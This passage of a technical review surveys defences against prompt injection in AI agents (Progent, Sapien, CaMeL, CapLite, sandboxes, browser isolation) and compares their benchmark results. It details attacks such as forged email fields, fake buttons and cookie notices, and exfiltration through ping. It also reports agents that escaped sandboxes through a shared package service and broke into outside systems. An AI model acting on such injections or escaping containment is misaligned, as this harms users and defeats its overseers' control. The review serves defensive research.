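The wording of an approval request also matters. If an agent has taken Bob's address from an email, the question "Send the reminder to Bob?" omits the address, which is the only thing worth checking. A better request would show the address and its source, an email from an outside sender. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work, but suggest using the labels, which an attacker can't change. That seems wiser than relying on an explanation from the planner, because a planner that has read hostile text may repeat the attacker's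 explanation.

### When a verified sender should count

Some exceptions could depend on who wrote the data. Mail servers can use the DMARC standard to authenticate an email's stated sender address, and the publisher of a software library can cryptographically sign its documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures like these could justify less restrictive labels if a policy explicitly allows it. A signature establishes where data came from, but not whether it is safe or correct.

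Attackers can have genuine addresses too. Anyone can register a domain and send authenticated mail from it, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a bug report with Cline. Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with emails that contained injections and came from the attacker's own address. The sender field was accurate, so the address went onto the list of acceptable destinations. Only one of the 126 attacks worked on an undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it because the attacker had repeated the address in the body of the email. An attacker who just asked for a reply wouldn't need to repeat the address, so the destination check might let that reply through.

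Verification is more useful when the user already knows the sender and the policy defines what that sender may decide. In Task C, a verified colleague might be allowed to add meetings directly, while a stranger's request needs the user's approval. But the colleague may have forwarded a stranger's text, so the permission should stay narrow. In Task D, a verified bill from the landlord could set this month's rent up to an agreed limit. It shouldn't be able to change the account number, since someone who had broken into the landlord's mailbox would most want to change that.

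## Sandboxes and checks on each tool call

A developer can also limit what the agent can do after reading hostile text, without removing that text from its context. Operating systems have long limited programs in the same way. Any program might misbehave, so each is given too little power to do much damage.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle for secure systems. Enforcing it requires a reference monitor, a component outside the program that checks every action against a policy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) requires that the program be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and that the monitor be small enough for people to verify.

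A reference monitor only decides whether each tool call the agent requests may run. Unlike separation, it doesn't keep the attacker's words away from the planner, so the agent may still read an injection and request whatever the attacker wants. CaMeL and FIDES combine such a check with separation. Used alone, the check is much easier to add to an existing agent, and it can also stop harmful calls caused by the model's own mistakes.

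### Rules for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference monitor for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. Ordinary code applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's request, so it can continue with the task.

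A model writes the rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything else. For Task B, which sends a colleague a summary of three emails, it might write these two, in simplified notation:

```
allow read_emails when number == 3
allow send_email when to == "sam@example.com"
```

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address, and the agent obeys. Progent blocks the call to `send_email` because no rule allows that address.

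But the attacker can stay within the rule by using the email to get the agent to add a line to the summary saying that a supplier has a new bank account. Progent allows the message because it goes to Sam, who then reads the false account number in an email from a trusted colleague. A rule for `body` wouldn't help much, since nobody knows what the summary should say before reading the emails. Progent also checks each call separately, so these rules would let the agent send Sam the same message a hundred times. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

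Some tasks need permissions that the request doesn't reveal. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, and the list asks for a summary on Slack. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. After the agent reads it, a model proposes a new policy that adds the Slack tool. That model has read untrusted text, so Progent checks its proposal with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

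$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver accepts a change without approval if it only narrows permissions, such as restricting Slack messages to one recipient. Any other change, such as adding the Slack tool, needs approval. The solver can't tell whether the task needs an expansion or an attacker asked for it.

### How Progent has done in tests

In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing in these runs and the low rates depend on how well the model wrote and updated the policies. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated. With a careful human reviewer it was zero, and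 only 6% of updates needed approval. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different genuine hotel, because these are outside Progent's scope.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three applications and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack to get the policy-writing model to permit a harmful action by describing it as a routine step that the user had already authorised.

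| Application | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

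Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace application, it halved utility and prevented no attacks, because the undefended agent never carried one out there.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the milder wording meant to fool the policy-writing model was also less likely to persuade the agent. Its low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten template on one weak model, without searching for better wording. Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, including an automated search, and these raised attack success only slightly.

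Narisetty and colleagues end by asking whether an attack that uses only authorised actions could succeed. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Beyond Instruction Override* that it can. They wrote 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision in the user's own task. In one, the agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item using the platform's order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a false reason for refunding $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool either way, so checking only whether the tool is permitted doesn't protect the seller.

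Averaged over five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against an undefended agent and 15.4% of the time with Progent. Progent also reduced utility without an attack from 95.3% to 74.9%. In a closer look at two of the models, it blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls that the agents attempted. The attacks got through, though they weren't designed to beat Progent, because they needed few permissions beyond those the task already required.

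### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A policy can be tighter if it takes account of what the agent has already done and read. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system in which a model writes a policy as a pattern of permitted calls. For Task B, the pattern might be:

```
read_emails(number=3)@mail . send_email(to="sam@example.com")
```

The dot means "followed by", so the agent can send Sam one message, and only after reading the emails. The name `mail` stores what the agent read so later checks can refer to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the recipient and amount to match an entry in the transaction history. Sapien can also have a model check whether Sam's message is a fair summary. An attacker might fool that model, but the agent could still send only one message, and only to Sam.

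Most tests of these defences can't separate the protection a policy gives from the model's own resistance to injections. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming the attacker completely controls the agent, then checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

Across four models, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacker's goals mostly required the same tools as the user's task. Sapien ruled out 62% to 85% of those attacks, while the list ruled out 22% to 35%. With Sapien, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than it did without a policy. It was also much slower, mainly because writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds.

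About four fifths of the attacks that Sapien didn't rule out depended on the meaning of text. Most of these put false content into a message or file the agent was allowed to write. In others, as in Task D, the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the model wrote part of the policy from text the attacker controlled.

### When the tool is a shell

Rules on arguments suit a payment tool, which takes a recipient and an amount. Coding agents usually have a shell, where one argument can contain a whole program, and a simple rule can't determine what that program will do. Tiffany and colleagues removed Toolathlon's tool for running Python partly for this reason. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to a coding agent by splitting each shell command into parts and checking them against a list. This adaptation didn't measurably improve security, but the result doesn't extend to other adaptations.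 Lists of safe commands can also include commands that attackers can misuse. Claude Code let `ping` run without approval, and an attack used it to send out secret keys.

An operating-system sandbox checks what a command does instead of how it is written. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits whenever a program, or any other program it starts, tries to open a file or a network connection. A Python script that deletes a file therefore faces the same limits as `rm`. A typical sandbox for a coding agent lets commands write only inside the project's folder and connect only to approved sites. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code offers an optional sandbox, alongside permission rules and a model that assesses actions.

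Limits on file access can stop a hijacked agent from reading keys elsewhere on the machine or altering the user's other programs. Limits on network access can stop it from contacting the attacker's server. Network limits would also have stopped the `ping` leak if they had covered the address lookups that carried the keys out.

An attacker can still use whatever access the agent needs to do its job. An agent allowed to edit a project can add hostile code to it, which the user might later run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox allows connections to GitHub, the agent may be able to upload secrets to the attacker's own GitHub project. A sandbox helps even less with email and payments, because a genuine payment and a fraudulent one both go to the same bank's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between the user's wishes, which concern people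 and purposes, and the files and connections that the operating system handles.

The paper also describes an escape from sandboxes at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards on the models turned off, agents ran in separate sandboxes that restricted their internet access. They all could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and it gave them much wider internet access because it could make outside requests for them. Its shared storage also let agents in different sandboxes communicate. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

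This incident supports the serious objection that a capable enough agent will escape any sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandboxes failed because their limits didn't cover the package service. In Anderson's terms, the agents could act without invoking the monitor. The paper adds that people can read explicit rules, check them against a specification, and tighten them without permitting anything the old rules prevented.

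Those are good reasons to prefer explicit rules to a model's good behaviour, but they don't show that anyone can fully contain a very capable agent. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to check completely, and a large package service is hard to verify. The paper acknowledges that containment is especially difficult when it depends on such services. A developer could reduce the risk by giving each agent a fixed, read-only set of packages, but the agent then couldn't install others.

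### Who writes the policy

An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The tools a general-purpose agent needs depend on the request. It needs the payment tool to refund a customer but not to summarise an inbox, so a permanent rule about payments will be wrong for one of these requests. Somebody has to write exact rules for each request, and few users would want to do it themselves.

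Progent and Sapien use a model to write the policy. That model normally reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions when it writes the first policy, so an attacker can't influence it unless hostile text gets into the request. This happened with Progent after the agent compressed its context.

The model can still misunderstand the request, and the reference monitor will then enforce a mistaken policy. One Sapien policy blocked the correct booking because it required "London Luxury Hotel", while the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Another policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money.

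Even a perfect translator can't add details that the user left out. A request to "handle my inbox" could cover almost anything an email tool can do, so Sapien writes a broad policy. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either, and one may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting such requests and asking the user for clarification before writing the policy.

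*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* wants proof that a policy matches the request. Ideally, the two would agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. The paper identifies three obstacles:

- Somebody has to define words such as "sensitive" and "trusted" in terms of the agent's actual data and tools.
- Comparing an English sentence with a formal rule requires judgement, so any automatic check will sometimes be wrong.
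- No existing translator comes with a limit on how far its policy can depart from what the user meant.

Standing rules are easier, because an organisation can write and check them in advance. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a written policy document into rules and checks them for defects before the agent uses them, so no model has to write or update rules while the agent works. This would suit a company's limit on refunds, but it couldn't restrict an agent to read-only tools when a particular user asks only for a summary. Progent can combine standing rules with a policy for the task. It applies the organisation's rules first, and the task policy can't allow anything they forbid.

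A model can also judge each call as it comes up. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, which distinguishes text that prompted an action from evidence that the user authorised it. If an email lists an address as contact information, SARA treats the address as ordinary data. If the email asks the agent to forward a report there, SARA records that an outsider proposed the address as a recipient. The agent can then send something to that address only if the user's request supports it, even if the address later appears in a harmless search result.

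SARA kept attack success at or below 0.63% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with two older models. However, the attacks used four fixed wordings, and many defences inside the model had similar scores before attackers adapted to them. Nobody can verify SARA in the way Anderson wanted, because its decisions also depend on a model's interpretation of the situation.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training an agent's own model to resist injections can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues against relying on training alone. Requests are ambiguous, and a small change to the input can make a model behave differently, so the paper calls for an independent check before every protected action. Ambiguity is also a problem for model-written policies, since a model has to interpret the same vague request. Their advantage is that the model can do so before the agent reads anything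 from an attacker, but this advantage is lost whenever the policy has to depend on what the agent finds.

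## Agents that must look before each step, and data that lies

An agent that works through a screen depends on what it finds at almost every step. A computer-use agent gets a screenshot, clicks or types, and then gets another screenshot showing the result. Browser agents do the same on web pages, though many read the page as text instead of a screenshot. Coding agents choose their next step from source code and error messages, which is why the strictly split bug-fixing agent that Hu and colleagues tested fixed nothing.

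Clicks also give a policy very little to check. A call to `send_email` names a recipient, which a policy can compare with a list. A call to `click(640, 380)` could log the user in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use but leaves out its policies, largely for this reason, and relies on the fixed plan alone.

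### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Foerster and colleagues point out that although a screen could show an effectively unlimited number of things, only a few situations are likely at any one step. If the user wants something from a website, the browser is either open or closed, and a cookie notice either blocks the page or doesn't. A planner that can't see the screen can still write a branch for each case.

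One of their test tasks is to browse the natural products database on a website about medicines. A much shortened plan, with simplified function names, might look like this:

```python
screen = describe_screen("Is a website open, or the desktop?")
if matches(screen, "The desktop is showing"):
    click(find("the browser icon"))
page = list_page_elements()
if matches(page, "A cookie notice is visible"):
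    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))
click(find("the site's own search box"))
type_text("natural products")
```

Three of these functions use a quarantined model:

- `describe_screen` sends a screenshot to a vision model, which returns a short description.
- `matches` has a language model compare that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance. The answer, which selects the branch, can only be that the condition holds, fails or is unclear.
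- `find` has the vision model locate a button and return its coordinates, and the interpreter clicks there.

The agent keeps CaMeL's control-flow integrity, but its plans are much longer than those for ordinary tools.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
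| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that don't run, but they are still worth writing. In the full method, the planner's instructions tell it to observe the screen and verify a guess before acting, and they include routines for common obstacles such as cookie notices and failed clicks. On 60 tasks, the agent solved 35 within three attempts using the full method, compared with 11 using the basic prompt.

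### What the agent could still do

Foerster and colleagues tested their agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, had solved with no defence. With a fixed plan and Claude as the vision model, the agent solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

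This measure, pass@5, overstates the agent's practical performance because it counts a task as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds. That assumes somebody can pick out the right one. Foerster and colleagues call it an upper bound and hope that software will eventually choose among the plans. But a user's own computer doesn't reset between attempts, and a failed attempt may already have deleted or sent something. On the first attempt the agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. This figure slightly understates its performance relative to the undefended agent, which solved all 109 by definition but would probably fail some of them on a second run.

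The reported improvement of up to 19% for small open models has a similar problem. On the whole benchmark, the small model UI-TARS scored 24.4% in one attempt with no defence and 29.0% in three attempts with a fixed plan. On first attempts alone, it solved 60 tasks without a plan and 51 with one. The plans also came from a much larger model.

Swapping the planner changed the number of tasks solved from 4 to 12 on a set of 17. The choice of vision model had little effect, with scores on a set of 60 tasks staying between 65% and 68% within five attempts. Better planners should therefore narrow the gap without any change to the design.

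The researchers also adapted FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time. They had to let the planner read yes-or-no answers about the screen so it could choose between branches. Because the information in these answers adds up, they limited the number of calls and how often the planner could reuse one variable. Within five attempts, FIDES solved 40 of the 60 tasks and CaMeL 39. But FIDES sends its planner the full history at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. On 17 tasks, FIDES cost about $76 and CaMeL about $5, not counting the vision model, which ran locally.

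### Steering the agent down a permitted branch

Nearly every browsing plan has a branch that closes cookie notices, and anyone who buys an advertisement can exploit it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The agent ran only steps that the planner had written, but when the interpreter searched for the cookie button, the vision model returned the position of the fake one, and the click opened the attacker's website.

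This is branch steering, in which false content leads the agent down a permitted but harmful path, as a false meeting request can in Task C. Computer-use plans give attackers many more openings, because each plan has an average of 24 branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer, compared with about two in an AgentDojo plan. In a second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement until the vision model chose the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

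One cross-check compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and another uses a second vision model to compare the answer with the screenshot. The checks caught roughly half of the fake cookie notices and missed the altered pixels. They also stopped some harmless tasks, mostly because they flagged genuine cookie notices as fake. Instructions that caught more kinds of attack also stopped more legitimate tasks.

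The fixed plan still limits the damage. One false answer is enough to send the agent to an attacker's site, but an attacker can divert a payment only if the user's plan already includes one and the user is logged in at that moment. The attacker also needs at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button.

### False data that looks trustworthy

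An attacker can inject false facts for the agent to use in the user's task, rather than an order that gives it a new task. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) study falsehoods that imitate data the agent has good reason to trust, such as the sender of an email or the record of its own tool calls.

Let $M$ be the model, $I$ its instructions, $T$ the trusted data and $U$ the untrusted data. The attacker inserts some text $A$ into the untrusted data, written $U \| A$. An injected instruction succeeds if the model behaves almost as though $A$ were part of its instructions:

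$$M(I, (T,\, U \| A)) \approx M(I \| A, (T,\, U))$$

Data injection succeeds if the model behaves almost as though $A$ were trusted data:

$$M(I, (T,\, U \| A)) \approx M(I, (T \| A,\, U))$$

A model could therefore get a perfect score on Zverev and colleagues' measure of how well models separate instructions from data and still fall for the second attack.

The attack works because tool results usually arrive in a format that uses punctuation to separate fields, such as an email's sender and its body. An attacker writes a body that seems to end one email and begin another from somebody else. The email tool marks the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary characters, so conventional software still reads the forged email as part of the body, but language models often mistake it for a separate email. Across six models from late 2025, forgeries like this changed the answer in 31% to 43% of tests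 on JSON, a common data format. They worked about as often when the attacker used the wrong punctuation, such as dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

Choi and colleagues also attacked real products. In one test, a review on a shopping site contained text imitating a "Read more" button, but with the identifier of the site's real "Buy now" button. Agents that were only summarising reviews tried to click "Read more" and clicked "Buy now" instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each element a random identifier that an attacker can't predict.

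In another test, a stranger posted a GitHub comment that imitated a fix from the project's maintainer. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, the comment could lead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run the attacker's command. By default, the agents asked for approval first, but they told the user that the fix came from the maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

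The researchers added 108 data injections to AgentDojo to compare defences, and ran them on GPT-5.2. Ordinary instruction injections succeeded against the undefended agent only 0.2% of the time.

| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| A model that checks whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| Random field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL with no policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary label checks | 23.1% |
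| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict label checks | 0% |

Ordinary label checks added little to CaMeL because a bug removed the labels from values that the quarantined model extracted from tool results. Strict checks, which also track implicit flows, stopped every attack, but utility was only 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Random field names and Progent kept utility above 80%. Random names failed mainly when the attacker added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent totalled the list.

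### Whether separation is to blame

Suppose an email in Task B falsely says that a client has cancelled the project. The quarantined model summarises it accurately, and the summary goes to the right colleague. The email contains no instructions, its sender is not forged, and all its labels are correct. A careful human assistant who had only the emails would probably have passed on the same claim.

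This error is no more a failure of separation than a false address in a database is a failure of the parameterised query that stored it. The agent could prevent the error only by checking the claim against another source. Scanning for attacks wouldn't help much. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a well-developed injection to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

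A forged sender is a different kind of failure, because the email tool records who sent the message. Ordinary software could read the sender field and pass the address on. The agent makes the mistake because a model instead works out the sender from the whole record, which mixes trusted and untrusted parts. The developers have put the boundary in the wrong place, keeping untrusted text away from the planner but not separating the fields of each email. SPILLWAY's software takes addresses directly from the sender field, so it should be much harder to fool this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also predicts a gap here, since false data can reach a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instructions.

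Separation probably does make the agent more vulnerable to the fake cookie notice. A planner that could see the page might notice that the notice was inside an advertisement, or that the last click had led somewhere odd. Foerster and colleagues' planner never learns which page the agent is on, and each search for a cookie button starts afresh. But a planner that can see the page can also read instructions planted there, and following them can do far more damage than clicking the wrong button. Keeping the planner from seeing the page therefore seems the better risk for an agent with access to a bank account, but it may not be worth the lost performance for one that only looks up train times.

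### What browser makers do

Makers of browser agents mostly let the planner read the page and try to limit what happens next. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to disappear completely. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a large improvement in its model's resistance but still calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

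In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops one site's pages from reading or controlling another site's content. An agent that reads one tab and types in the next can carry data between sites despite this policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that their designs varied widely. According to the University of Washington, where both work, four of the seven gave attackers ways around the policy, and the researchers demonstrated an attack on one. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends extending the policy to agents.

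Google's design for Chrome does roughly this. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of sites for each task. The agent may read sites in the first set, and may also click and type on sites in the second. A gating function that never receives page content selects the relevant sites. Data from the readable sites can go only to sites where the agent may type, and the model doesn't receive content from sites outside both sets, even if it is embedded in a permitted page. This would probably remove the fake cookie notice if the advertisement came from another site. The design also partly solves the problem of meaningless clicks, because the browser can always determine which site a click will reach.

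Chrome's first release had a simpler version that tracked only the second set. Restricting which sites the agent can use also can't stop an attack that stays within one site, such as a review that imitates a button on the same shop's page. For such attacks, Chrome adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's request. This reverses the dual-LLM pattern, since the planner is the model that reads the page. The critic might still approve a click on "Read more" if the description repeated the forged name. Chrome is also designed to ask the user before purchases, payments and messages, and before the agent opens banking or medical sites.

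OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some callers to lie, so it caps refunds as well as training the worker. Similarly, ChatGPT checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to an outside party, and if so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what it would send. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule for links that the agent opens automatically. The exact address must already be in an index built by a web crawler with no access to users' data, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Allowing any address on a list of reputable sites would be less safe, because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

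The rule should block leaks like the one in EchoLeak, where an image's address carried confidential data. OpenAI states that the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. The rule also allows an implicit flow, because the agent's choice of page can reveal confidential data.

Anthropic lists similar defenses for Claude in Chrome: training against malicious instructions, scanners, a list of blocked sites, user-controlled permissions, and confirmation before certain risky actions. In Choi and colleagues' test with the fake button, Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but didn't identify the element or give a reason. A user could have caught the mistake if the browser had shown the real button's name, "Buy now", from its own record of the page.

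Websites have confirmation screens too, and an agent may click through them on the user's behalf. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text injected into a page can make browser agents authorise access that the user didn't mention in the task. A site's consent screen protects the user only if the browser leaves the decision to a person.

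## What separation costs in completed tasks, tokens and labour

Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions may cause the agent to fail tasks it would otherwise complete. Under attack, the agent may complete more or fewer tasks than an undefended one. It usually needs more tokens and time, and developers have to write labels, output formats and policies before it can run. AgentDojo's utility scores measure the lost tasks, and software can count tokens and seconds, but published results rarely include developers' time.

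An undefended agent also completes fewer tasks under attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o completed 83% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. They then added the Sanitizer, a filter that uses a model to rewrite each tool result and remove anything that looks like an injection. The completion rate fell to 74% without an attack but rose to 69% under attack. At these rates, the filtered agent would complete more tasks overall only if attackers reached more than about a third of them. Few agents face attacks that often, so the completion rate without an attack is the better guide to how many tasks a defence loses day to day.

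### CaMeL's published figures

In CaMeL's best-known result, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with o3, compared with 84% for the undefended model. The loss appears to be larger with GPT-4o. The CaMeL paper reported about 54% with that model, with or without an attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeat that figure because they couldn't fully reproduce it. Their own result for undefended GPT-4o was 83%, which suggests a loss of about 29 points, though the two numbers come from different teams' runs.

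With GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The mean run took 13,463 input tokens and the median run took 3,643, so a few very long runs raised the average, probably because the planner had to repair its program several times. On one set of attacked banking and Slack tasks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and the filter took 3,348.

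### Small models that write their own security rules

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defences on 15 open models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Besides CaMeL and Progent, they tested IPIGuard, in which the model draws up a graph of tool calls before reading any data, and DRIFT, in which the model plans a sequence of calls and writes a checklist for their arguments. Each run used the same model for every role. The table shows average results on AgentDojo, including those for CapLite, the team's own design.

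| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

In the four older defences, ordinary code enforces something the model has written, so the model's mistakes can weaken the defence. A bad Progent policy permits calls it should block, and attacks got through it on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, larger models let more attacks through with Progent and IPIGuard, because they were also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

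A bad CaMeL program usually fails to run. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and on Granite 4.2 8B the share was 68%. These failures block attacks but also leave the user's task undone. The planner can go through up to ten rounds of repairs before it stops.

These results probably overstate how much CaMeL reduces task completion with a well-chosen model. Xu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode and limited most replies to 2,048 tokens, whereas CaMeL's 77% came from a reasoning model. Still, being good at calling tools one at a time clearly doesn't make a model good at writing the whole program in advance. Qwen3.5-9B completed 94% of the tasks with no defence and 32% with CaMeL.

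### How CapLite works

CapLite doesn't let the model write any security rules. It takes them from the tool descriptions and the user's request.

1. The planner reads only the request and the tool descriptions, and returns at most ten tool calls. It copies each argument from the request or leaves a placeholder. Nothing later can add or reorder the calls that change something, such as sending an email.
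2. The same model, in a second role, makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt them to what it finds.
3. Ordinary code extracts possible values for each placeholder from the results, and the model picks one. For a recipient or an amount, the code offers only values that also appear in the request.
4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. A mediator, which is also ordinary code, checks each call before it runs.

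Let $\mathcal{G}(q)$ be the set of values that the request $q$ states, including addresses, account numbers and every phrase of up to eight tokens. Let $A(w)$ be the values in call $w$ that decide whom or what it affects. Unless the user confirms a missing value, the mediator allows the call only if

$$A(w) \subseteq \mathcal{G}(q)$$

The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1.

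In Task B, CapLite can send the summary because the user typed the colleague's address, though an attacker can still corrupt the summary's text. CapLite is poorly suited to Task C because its plans have no branches, so a calendar entry can't depend on what the emails contain. In Task D, the planner would have to guess that the file is a bill, and CapLite would still prompt the user to confirm the account number.

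No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs. That count excludes one AgentDojo attack goal that needs no tool call, which is to make the agent repeat a sentence from a hotel review in its answer. CapLite repeated the sentence in the example the team examined, while CaMeL's planner never read the review.

CapLite suits models that can't write programs reliably. Gemma 4 12B usually can, and with that model CaMeL's task completion rate under attack was 13.5 percentage points higher than CapLite's, partly because CaMeL supports loops and branches.

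### Tasks that change as they run

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences that plan early look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues classed 20 of the tasks as data-dependent, but a program with a conditional branch can handle some of those without changing its plan.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. They average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all require a change of plan. Each also contains a genuine third-party instruction that the agent needs, such as one on a checkout page to log in first. These are the results for GPT-4o.

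| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, an injection detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, so its perfect security score is worthless here. Progent completed 25% with Gemini. Li and colleagues blame the larger number of tools, which made it harder for the model to write an accurate policy. The model's errors then accumulated over a long task until they blocked almost every useful tool.

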